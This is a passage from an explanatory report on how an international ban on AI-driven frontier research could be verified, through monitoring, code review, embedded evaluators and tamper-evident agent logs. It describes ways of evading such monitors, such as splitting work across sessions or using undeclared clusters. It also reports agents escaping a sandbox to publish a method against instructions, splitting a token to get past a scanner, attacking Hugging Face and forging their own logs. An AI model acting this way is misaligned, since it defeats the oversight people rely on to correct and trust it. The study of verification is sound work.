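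| Training review | All code for a training job | Inspectors or an automatic reviewer | Whether the job uses new methods that matter for frontier AI | Scher names none |
| Records on request | Code changes, computing jobs, meeting notes | Inspectors | The contents of the records they ask for | Facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Approved models | The identity of the model on each chip | An automatic check | Whether the model is on the list | Copy protection for films and music |

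As ways to verify an agreement, all five appear to exist only on paper.

### An invented case

Suppose an agreement forbids new training methods that would make general-purpose AI cheaper to develop. A company that used to build frontier models now runs existing ones on a declared cluster. It also trains a medical model there, which the agreement allows. An engineer asks a research agent to shorten the medical model's training.

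The agent works out a new rule for updating a model's weights, programs it, and tests it for an hour on eight H100 chips. The test model learns faster. Nothing in the rule is specific to medicine, so it would probably work for a general language model too. The agent then requests 256 chips for a day from the cluster's scheduler.

A medical project may turn into forbidden research because the company planned it or because nobody noticed the change. Scher suggests that organizations register their research plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidents. If a forbidden experiment takes place anyway, either the verifier misjudged the plan or the company bypassed registration, so the company can't easily plead ignorance. American ethics boards already review medical studies this way, but an agent that proposes a dozen experiments every morning would need automatic review. The reviewer would also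 have to predict where the research might lead, which Scher considers inherently difficult.

### Reading the agent's plans

The agent describes its idea in text before it runs anything, so inference monitoring offers the earliest chance to catch the experiment. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would read the session and flag the new rule. Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but that it would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything.

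The company could also disguise the work by splitting it across sessions. The agent could derive a formula in one session, write the code in another, and compare the results in a third, so that each session looked like ordinary mathematics or programming. Scher compares this with jailbreaking, in which users word their prompts to get past a model's safeguards.

Forbidden sessions would also be rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose the cluster handles 100,000 sessions a day and ten contain forbidden research. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. People would have to read the flagged sessions to find the nine violations, and much of the lawful work they read would be confidential.

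OpenAI already monitors the agents it uses internally, but for misbehavior by the agents rather than treaty breaches. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test the system from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified this. OpenAI also had every reason to want its monitor to work, while a company cheating on a treaty would want the monitor to miss breaches.

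### Reviewing the code and the records

Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first among the twelve mechanisms for declared organizations. The reviewing system would compare the agent's program with known training methods and report whether it contains a new one. The inspectors would not have to see the method itself.

But they would need to know that the review took place every time. The reviewing system would also have to be skilled enough, hard to jailbreak, and not inclined to sabotage the verification. Even then, the company could show it one program and run another. To prevent this, the company could record a hash of every reviewed program, and the chips could attest that they had loaded a program with that hash. Today's attestation, however, needs extra software to cover code loaded after startup, as the section on chips explained.

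An agent might get the same gain by choosing better training data as by changing the code. This would hardly appear in the code, and Scher expects it to be difficult to detect. A rule could limit the share of AI-generated text in the training data, and inspectors could check compliance with AI-text detectors. They would first have to establish which data the company actually used, and the methods Choi and colleagues developed for this are not ready for use.

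If nobody notices a prohibited experiment at the time, inspectors may still find it in the company's records. Scher suggests that high-risk organizations keep notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hand over whatever the inspectors select. He considers this easier to introduce than permanent auditors, but thinks it would provide weaker evidence. In a stricter version, the organization would keep a cryptographically signed ledger of all its code, which auditors could examine later.

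Suppose inspectors arrive a month after the agent's experiment. The list of jobs shows eight chips in use for an hour, so the ledger should contain the program that ran on them. If it doesn't, the company has to explain why. This only works if both records are tamper-evident, so that the company can't rewrite them without being detected.

### Reviewing the larger run

At peak speed, the one-hour test used about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP. The run on 256 chips would use 2.2 × 10^22, which is above the 10^22 threshold for approval in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would get the training code and check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The agent's rule would fail this check because it is new and relevant to frontier AI.

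Scher ranks this review first among the five checks on declared chips, largely because it would also hinder secret projects. A group with a small hidden cluster could invent a method there but would want far more chips to use it fully. The largest clusters would be monitored, so the group would have to submit the method for review or do without those clusters.

Scher leaves open whether the review should cover all training or only runs above a threshold. If the agent asked for 112 chips instead of 256, the one-day run would use 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the draft's threshold. Reviewing all training would cover that run too. But an agent like the one in the first section starts fifteen experiments a day, so people could not review them all without slowing the lawful ones.

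If the company got its method past the reviewers, the resulting model might be better than its declared training could explain, so Scher includes independent tests of finished models. An unexpectedly good result would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove a violation, because researchers can't yet predict accurately how much ability a training run should produce. Another limitation is that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

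### Limiting which models the chips may run

A verifier could also prevent the experiment by keeping capable research agents off the chips. The rule could be a list of approved models, a list of forbidden ones, or a limit on model size. Scher's reasoning supports a list of approved models, because it is hard to show that a given model can't do forbidden research.

To get a model approved, its developer could remove AI research from the training data, try to make the model unlearn it, or train the model to refuse such work. None of these methods is reliable at present. For new models, Scher gives the example of a rule that caps code at 5 percent of the training data and requires the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. In a dataset of ten trillion tokens, that would still allow 500 billion tokens of code. The rule would therefore depend heavily on the tests, which can't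 currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

For the medical project, the company needs an agent that can write and improve training programs, and an agent that can do this for a medical model can probably do it for a general one. A strict list would block the lawful project along with the forbidden experiment.

The chips would also have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult because much of the software and hardware is proprietary. The closest precedent Scher found is digital rights management, which uses cryptographic checks to prevent people from copying films and music, and it has a poor record.

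### AI inspectors that return only a verdict

The AI inspectors that the Institute for Progress lists could do the reading for most of these checks, so that only a verdict reaches the rival state. Scher has the same idea for code review. There appears to be no published working system, but the parts described in earlier sections could be combined like this:

1. The company and the verifier agree on a model, its instructions and a few possible answers, such as "complies", "violates" and "needs human review". Both keep a hash of the model and instructions.
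2. The company takes the agent's plan, code and results to a protected data center. Computers there compare the files with hashes recorded when the agent did the work.
3. The AI inspector reads the files without any connection to outside networks.
4. One of the agreed answers leaves the building, and the computers erase everything else.

In the invented case, the inspector would find that the new rule was not specific to medicine and answer "violates". The verifier would learn that the company had broken the agreement but not how the rule works.

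Even short answers can reveal secrets if the verifier can ask anything. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but 20 of them can identify one possibility among about a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how many the verifier can ask.

Wrong verdicts are harder to deal with, because the verifier can't check an answer without seeing the files. A recent investigation suggests wrong verdicts could be common. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Reading them all at one minute per message would take one person about 29 working weeks.

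Three outside researchers investigated the incident and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or incomplete. Newer models may do better, but an AI inspector would have the harder task of reading files that a company had prepared to mislead it.

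Each side might also suspect the other of hiding a back door in the inspector. They could use two inspectors, one from each side, much like the paired guarantee processors proposed for chips. But if the two disagreed, people would have to look at the secret files after all.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Scher also proposes that the verifier station full-time auditors in selected organizations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Dario Amodei similarly proposed, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" of September 12, 2026, that independent evaluators get lasting, employee-like access to AI companies. They would check whether a company follows its safety rules, report incidents and assess its models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside large banks.

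Holland & Knight describe this as the first of the essay's three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, possibly by limiting how they use AI to improve AI. The third would extend coordination to other countries and require international inspections. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

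Evaluators had some access before this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. During the test of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, the two researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

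*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, explains why testing a model shortly before release is not enough. The behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, when outsiders normally had no access. The paper also points out that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Testing a finished model can't establish compliance with a research ban either, because it doesn't show which experiments led to the model.

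On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The terms vary considerably. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes those at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe those at OpenAI.

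| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the employees they may speak to |
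| METR at OpenAI | One assessment agreed, another under discussion | Model checkpoints and monitoring records | Covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

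Publication was a difficult point in the negotiations because Anthropic and OpenAI both worried about trade secrets. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how redactions affect them. It can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

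NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's program as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. thezvi welcomes the four projects but agrees that they fall short, and notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the evaluators can see some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, but each evaluator's access depends on its task.

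Anthropic's choice of evaluators has also raised doubts. The first it named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties.

An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic might well find the invented experiment by reading the agent's session or asking the engineer about it, but one with Transluce's access would probably never find it. Even METR's access would leave a large gap under a research ban, because it excludes model architecture. The transformer was a new architecture, and a ban would have to cover the next invention of that kind.

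Current evaluators assess safety and do not look for forbidden research, since no agreement forbids any. METR has come close with a November review, listed on its website, of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. For an international agreement, the larger problem is that the companies choose their evaluators and set the terms. China would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit that an American company had invited.

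### Agents outside the declared clusters

Governments may face fewer objections to monitoring agents than to monitoring people, as Scher argues, but an agent is easy to copy to a place where nobody is monitoring it.

In the hypothetical case, the company could copy the agent's model to a few servers in an unregistered building and repeat the experiment there. None of the five checks would detect this. Scher considers such undeclared data centers the most difficult challenge, because they can house both the experiments and the agents that plan them. At present, a secret project also needs human experts, who are scarce and might reveal it, but once AI systems can do most of the research, the project will need only chips and a capable model.

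Keeping the models from spreading would help. Companies could improve their security, and governments could restrict the release of weights. But Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state, and a state may also have its own developers.

The remaining options are whistleblowers and intelligence services. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. Inspectors also need to know where to look. Data centers and chips are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and a small cluster has very little footprint.

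Criminal penalties might do more than detection to reduce banned research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative. The figure could be too low once agents are capable enough, because the few people still willing to break the law could replace the colleagues who left with copies of an agent.

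### Surveillance and leaks

Scher warns that governments could misuse several of his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of lawful research. Inference monitoring carries this risk more than most. He would apply the classifiers to all inference on the monitored chips, including users' prompts. On a cluster that also serves customers, this means screening private conversations, so the argument that people object less to monitoring AI systems no longer holds. A government could also add political criticism to the list of forbidden topics without building anything new.

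Exempting customers would protect their privacy, but the company's agent could then pose as a customer. The parties could instead require several states to approve any change to the classifiers' instructions, as FlexHEG proposes for rules on chips. This would make it harder to add new topics secretly, but it would not protect the people whose conversations set off false alarms.

Lawful research could suffer even if nobody abused the system. The company in the invented case might forbid its agents from improving any training program, since each improvement could also work for general-purpose AI. Clear rules and quick decisions on registered plans would reduce this effect, though the rules would be hard to write.

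Nuclear inspections offer some reassurance about leaks. States feared that IAEA inspectors would spy on their industries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the IAEA as reporting no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970, and no complaint about one from an inspected government. This is the agency's own account, but it covers several decades and a large amount of information. Other arms control inspections have used precautions such as escorting inspectors, examining their equipment, and keeping cameras from transmitting live pictures.

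The arrangements at AI companies are similar, with escorts and devices that stay on site. Companies have worried that evaluators could take what they learn to competitors, and OpenAI's terms also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These precautions protect files better than ideas, because an evaluator could remember a rule for updating weights and a rival could use it without seeing the company's code.

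## Signed records of what an agent did

Inspectors who ask for an agent's records need to know that the company has not rewritten them. Several designs from 2026 log an agent's actions in a way that lets inspectors detect later changes. The basic unit is the action record, a signed, ordered entry showing what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result.

Bindschaedler and colleagues had companies in mind rather than states. They start from cases such as a coding agent that deletes a company's database, or two companies that disagree about whether an agent had permission to act. Someone then has to establish which command ran, which safety rule allowed it, and whether a person approved it. Ordinary logs help engineers find faults, but they are weak evidence in a dispute because their owner can edit them.

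### Eight fields for one action

The Agent Flight Recorder intercepts each of an agent's tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, and writes an entry with eight fields. The example below uses the invented case from the last section, when the agent tests its new training rule on eight chips.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action that the model proposed | Run training program B on eight chips for an hour |
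| Policy evaluation | The safety rules that checked the action, and their verdicts | "Jobs of up to eight chips", version 12: allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they were shown | None required |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The command to the scheduler, with the hash of program B |
| Effects | The result, or an error message | Job 4471 finished; hash of the results file |
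| Context provenance | The sources that the agent used, with their hashes | The medical dataset and last night's results |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and tools | Agent version 3.2, scheduler tool version 1.8 |
| Delegation provenance | Who gave the agent the task, and with what authority | The planning agent: "shorten the medical model's training" |

Each entry records what the agent intended and what ran in separate fields, because the two can differ. If a faulty tool started the job on 80 chips, the entry would show both that number and the number the agent intended.

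An inspector with this entry could demand program B and reject any file with a different hash. The inspector could then read the program and see that the new rule is not specific to medicine. But the entry doesn't prove that the eight chips ran program B, that the results are genuine, or that the agent did nothing else during that hour. The hashes cover the agent's program and tools but not its model's weights.

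The entry also does not record why the agent tried the rule. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, because its form varies between models, it may contain private or valuable information, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. A company can investigate a deleted database without the reasoning, but an inspector enforcing a research ban would want it, and would have it only if the agent happened to save its plan to a file.

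### The chain, the tree and the published root

Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, as in the log from the first section. A chain alone does not protect the last entry, and a verifier who wants to check one entry has to work through many others. The recorder therefore also builds a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, from each batch of 100 entries.

Suppose a batch has only four entries, with the hashes a, b, c and d. The recorder hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get a single value, called the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the batch, the company supplies the entry, d and ab. The verifier can then do the following:

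1. Hash the entry to get c.
2. Hash c and d together to get cd.
3. Hash ab and cd together, and compare the result with the root.

If they match, the entry is the one the company originally recorded, and the verifier learns nothing about what the other three contain. For a batch of 100 entries, the company must supply only seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

The recorder also links each batch to the previous one:

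*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the root of the new batch's tree, *R*ₜ₋₁ is the value for the previous batch, ‖ means concatenation, and *H* is the hash function. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches. The company publishes each 32-byte *R*ₜ on a public blockchain.

The company keeps the full content of the entries, encrypted with a separate key for each. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. But the tool's name and the time are not encrypted, so a rival state that received many entries could work out how often the company runs experiments. Daley warns about this kind of leak.

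The blockchain is useful when two parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral keeper for the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on one. States with a treaty would have done so, and the company could send each root to the verifier.

### What the tests measured

The main tests used eight kinds of artificial tool calls, such as reading files, querying databases and asking for approval. In runs of 10,000 calls, the complete recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the recorder added about 27 microseconds, although the paper's abstract describes all 48 as added time. Roughly every hundredth entry took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign the new root for publication.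 Even this longer delay hardly matters for an agent that starts hour-long experiments.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real sessions of a coding agent and found a similar pattern. The sessions contained only 38 actions in total, and none involved an approval or a second agent.

To test the protection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table gives the share of changes the verifier detected.

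| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contains its hash. Forking means keeping two versions of the log and showing them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so only a root published earlier shows which one is the original. These results follow largely from how hashes work, so they confirm that the software works as intended but don't measure how hard it is to cheat.

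The operator can still rewrite entries before the recorder publishes their root. At one action per second and 100 entries per batch, this leaves a window of 100 seconds. Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Batches of ten would shorten the window to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. An operator might also deliberately delay publication, so someone has to watch for missing roots.

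### Actions that never reach the log

The Agent Flight Recorder explicitly excludes completeness, the guarantee that every action reaches the log, from its goals. A missing batch would break the links between batches, but an action left out of a batch would leave no trace. A prover could also start a second agent without a recorder.

This matters less in the disputes the recorder was designed for, where both sides usually know that something happened and disagree about the details. A verifier enforcing a research ban, however, may not know that an experiment took place.

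According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an operator can claim that its logs are complete and tamper-proof only if another party holds a checkpoint, such as a published root, and somebody compares the log with a record that the agent does not write. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a similar standard. The parties first choose which types of action must be accounted for. Every action of those types then needs an entry that fixes who acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence.

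The second record could come from the computer's operating system. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) used scientific computing clusters to test a program that monitors agents' requests to the operating system and signs the evidence, although the cluster's owner runs the program.

A signed record could also come from whoever receives the agent's request. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that an outside service sign a receipt for each call, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and publish it in a public log. If the agent in the example rented its eight chips from a cloud provider, the provider's receipt would reveal an experiment missing from the company's log. But if the agent used the company's own cluster, the company would also own the scheduler and could leave the job out of both the log and the receipts.

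The network gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues makes a record that the company can't alter, but it would miss this experiment because the training traffic never crosses the edge of the data center.

### Binding a record to a machine

A signature on an action record shows that the signer held the right key, but not which model or software produced the record. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. He wants to add something closer to a sealed flight recorder, which a manufacturer supplies and independent investigators open.

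His design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many ordinary computers contain. It joins the record to a signed statement about the machine like this:

1. As the machine starts, the TPM combines the hashes of the components it loads into a set of registers. Loading a different component, or the same ones in a different order, gives different values. One register covers the model.
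2. The agent acts, and its software writes a record of the action and computes a hash of the outcome.
3. An independent checker sends a new random number.
4. The TPM signs a statement containing the register values, the hash of the outcome and the random number.
5. The checker verifies the signature and the random number, and compares the registers with the values expected for the approved model and software.

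Sokolov tried four cases:

| What he did | Result |
|---|---|
| Left everything unchanged | Attested: the signature is valid and the registers match |
| Changed the model's hash, as if somebody had swapped the model | Contested: the signature is valid, but the registers don't match |
| Answered a new random number with an old statement | Expired: the statement isn't fresh |
| Combined a genuine statement with a forged outcome | Rejected: the outcome doesn't fit the signed hash |

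The checker reports separately whether the action had valid authorization. Sokolov is most interested in cases where the machine's state is contested but the record shows valid authorization, so an auditor who saw only the record would find nothing wrong.

All four results came from a software emulation of a TPM on one workstation. The action record was artificial, and a made-up value stood in for the hash of a real model. The experiment is a software demonstration of the protocol, as Sokolov stresses, and gives no evidence about the security of real hardware. Under a treaty, the prover would own that hardware and could attack it.

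The fourth case also covers only outcomes forged after the TPM signs. If the agent's software submits a false outcome beforehand, the TPM signs its hash like any other. The registers must therefore also cover the program that writes the record, and the verifier must have examined that program. Even then, the signature doesn't show that the model would give the same output again. To check that, the verifier needs the seed and settings for replay.

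Knowing which software is running is also not enough to predict what it will do, because the same agent can behave differently each time it runs, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*. They also found no standard in use for checking authority that passes through several agents, as it does when a planning agent hands experiments to others. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a system that would issue a certificate for the whole sequence of actions only if every step had authorization, blocked actions had no effect, and an auditor could reconstruct the sequence from the log.

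### A log on the user's own computer

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their computers, where no cloud company keeps a log. Zhang built a working prototype, PunkGo, and published its code. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and enough activity budget left, adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The user can also require approval for certain actions.

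On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries in the log, the proof for one entry was 448 bytes. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the software slowed down too much as the log grew. This performance is enough for one person's agents, but a research cluster could quickly outgrow it.

Unlike the Agent Flight Recorder, PunkGo has completeness among its stated guarantees, but only for actions that agents submit, have permission for and have the resources for. In one test, PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted actions and refused five others without recording them. This would be a problem for a treaty, because inspectors would want to know if an agent had tried to start a forbidden experiment and been refused. Zhang mentions logging refusals as a possible extension.

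PunkGo also relies on the agent to run its own commands and report the result, and checks only that the report has the right format. In the example, the agent could run program B and submit the hash of program A.

The prototype protects the user from the agent and assumes that the user is honest. Somebody with full control of the computer, as a company under inspection has over its own servers, could stop PunkGo, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang treats this threat as out of scope and suggests protected hardware and externally published roots as future defenses.

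### Records and weight snapshots

An action record shows in readable form who started which program and on what data, but it comes from software that the prover runs and could bypass. In contrast, the prover's ordinary software can't skip Shavit's weight snapshots, but the inspector can't interpret them without a training transcript.

Action records are also much smaller than snapshots. At two bytes per weight, a snapshot from one chip in the example cluster's training job takes up about 540 megabytes, about as much as a million 512-byte entries. Entries that included whole programs or plans would need more space, but a company could still record every action, whereas it can take snapshots only occasionally.

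An inspector could compare the agent's log with training snapshots, but rarely for small experiments, since most of those leave no snapshot. Readings from a power meter on every server would be more useful, because the meter would register even an hour of training, and the inspector could look for a matching entry in the agent's log.

### How developers watch their own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff used an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods.

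In one test, the model had to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its method.

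An agent invented a training method and published it in a submission without permission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting submissions cited the method, including one in which a competitor's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, built on it. The incident is a useful example for anyone designing a research ban. A tamper-evident log would have documented the release but could not have undone it.

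In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token. Each step could look acceptable alone, but together they were plainly an attempt to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused the model's use and built a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of single actions. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and may let the model continue. OpenAI tested it by re-running a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The re-runs were imperfect because OpenAI could not fully rebuild the original situations and the model didn't always repeat its behavior.

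The post doesn't mention signing the logs or keeping a copy outside OpenAI. OpenAI can supervise its own agents without these measures, but a treaty verifier would need them. In a treaty inspection, the user who can dismiss an alert would also work for the party being inspected.

Anthropic's supervision seems to rely heavily on automation as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, describing automatic reviews and control over what agents receive as input. At the next stage he describes, people would supervise hundreds or thousands of agents and step in only for exceptions. The paper objects that neither stage includes a check on whether anyone understands the agents' work. Without such a check, a company might struggle to explain its own records to an inspector.

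### What investigators could reconstruct

The August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents shows how well outsiders can work with a company's logs. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) received about 1,300 session transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

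By comparing the transcripts with the message board, the researchers could estimate how much was missing. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board, but that the transcripts covered only a little over 90 percent of it. Most transcripts lacked small parts, and some broke off early. The message board was also incomplete, because some agents had communicated elsewhere.

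The transcripts gave approximate times for the beginning and end of each session but not for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them. The Agent Flight Recorder would have prevented this problem, since each of its entries has a time and a position in the sequence.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries created by the agents. The agents had replaced part of the system that runs their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The cases found were small and obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries, because they were already false when the system logged them. Comparing intent with execution would have exposed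 them only if the agents could not reach the software that recorded the execution.

A verifier therefore has to allow for false records even from an honest company. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not the investigators, but the log was still false.

The transcripts also contained the models' full reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues used to explain why the agents acted as they did. The Agent Flight Recorder omits this reasoning. Even with the reasoning available, the investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on the AI agents that did much of the analysis. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They saw no sign of redaction, but signed roots from the time of the events would have let them check for later changes more reliably.

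### From company disputes to treaties

As of November 2026, no published design appears to combine signed action records with data-center verification between states. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies mechanisms for international AI agreements, while the papers on recorders deal mostly with companies and their auditors. For example, the design in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) publishes hashes on a blockchain, much as the Agent Flight Recorder does, to support company audits. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents another recorder, describes research on observing agents and holding them accountable as recent and mostly at the proposal stage.

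*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measures an agent's model, tools and instructions and compares them with approved versions before the agent runs. In its simulation, the same program makes and checks the measurement, so a signature is unnecessary, according to the paper. If states used the design to check each other, the measurement would come from a party that might be cheating, so it would need a signature.

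*Beyond Training* comes closer to joining the two fields, because it examines 20 ways of governing AI systems while they run and considers international agreements as one use for them. It finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is in commercial use. But it rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the AI system itself.

A combined system would need different evidence for each way of cheating. The table applies the earlier sections' tools to the eight-chip experiment.

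| What the company does | Effect on the agent's log | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the entry a week later | The hashes no longer match | The root that the verifier received on the day |
| Never records the experiment | None | Training on a power meter with no matching entry |
| Records a different program | None | Replay of part of the training |
| Records the program but describes its purpose falsely | None | A person or AI inspector who reads the code |

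Only the first row depends on the recorder alone. Replay would also need checkpoints and data that none of the eight fields contains.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, one way to narrow the second gap. All tool calls would pass through a gateway program in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware would attest that the program was unmodified. A treaty could require every research agent on a declared cluster to use such a gateway, and the verifier could inspect the gateway's code in advance. The company could then no longer switch off the recorder unnoticed. However, an agent might still find a route around the gateway, and the arrangement would be only as secure as the key inside the hardware.
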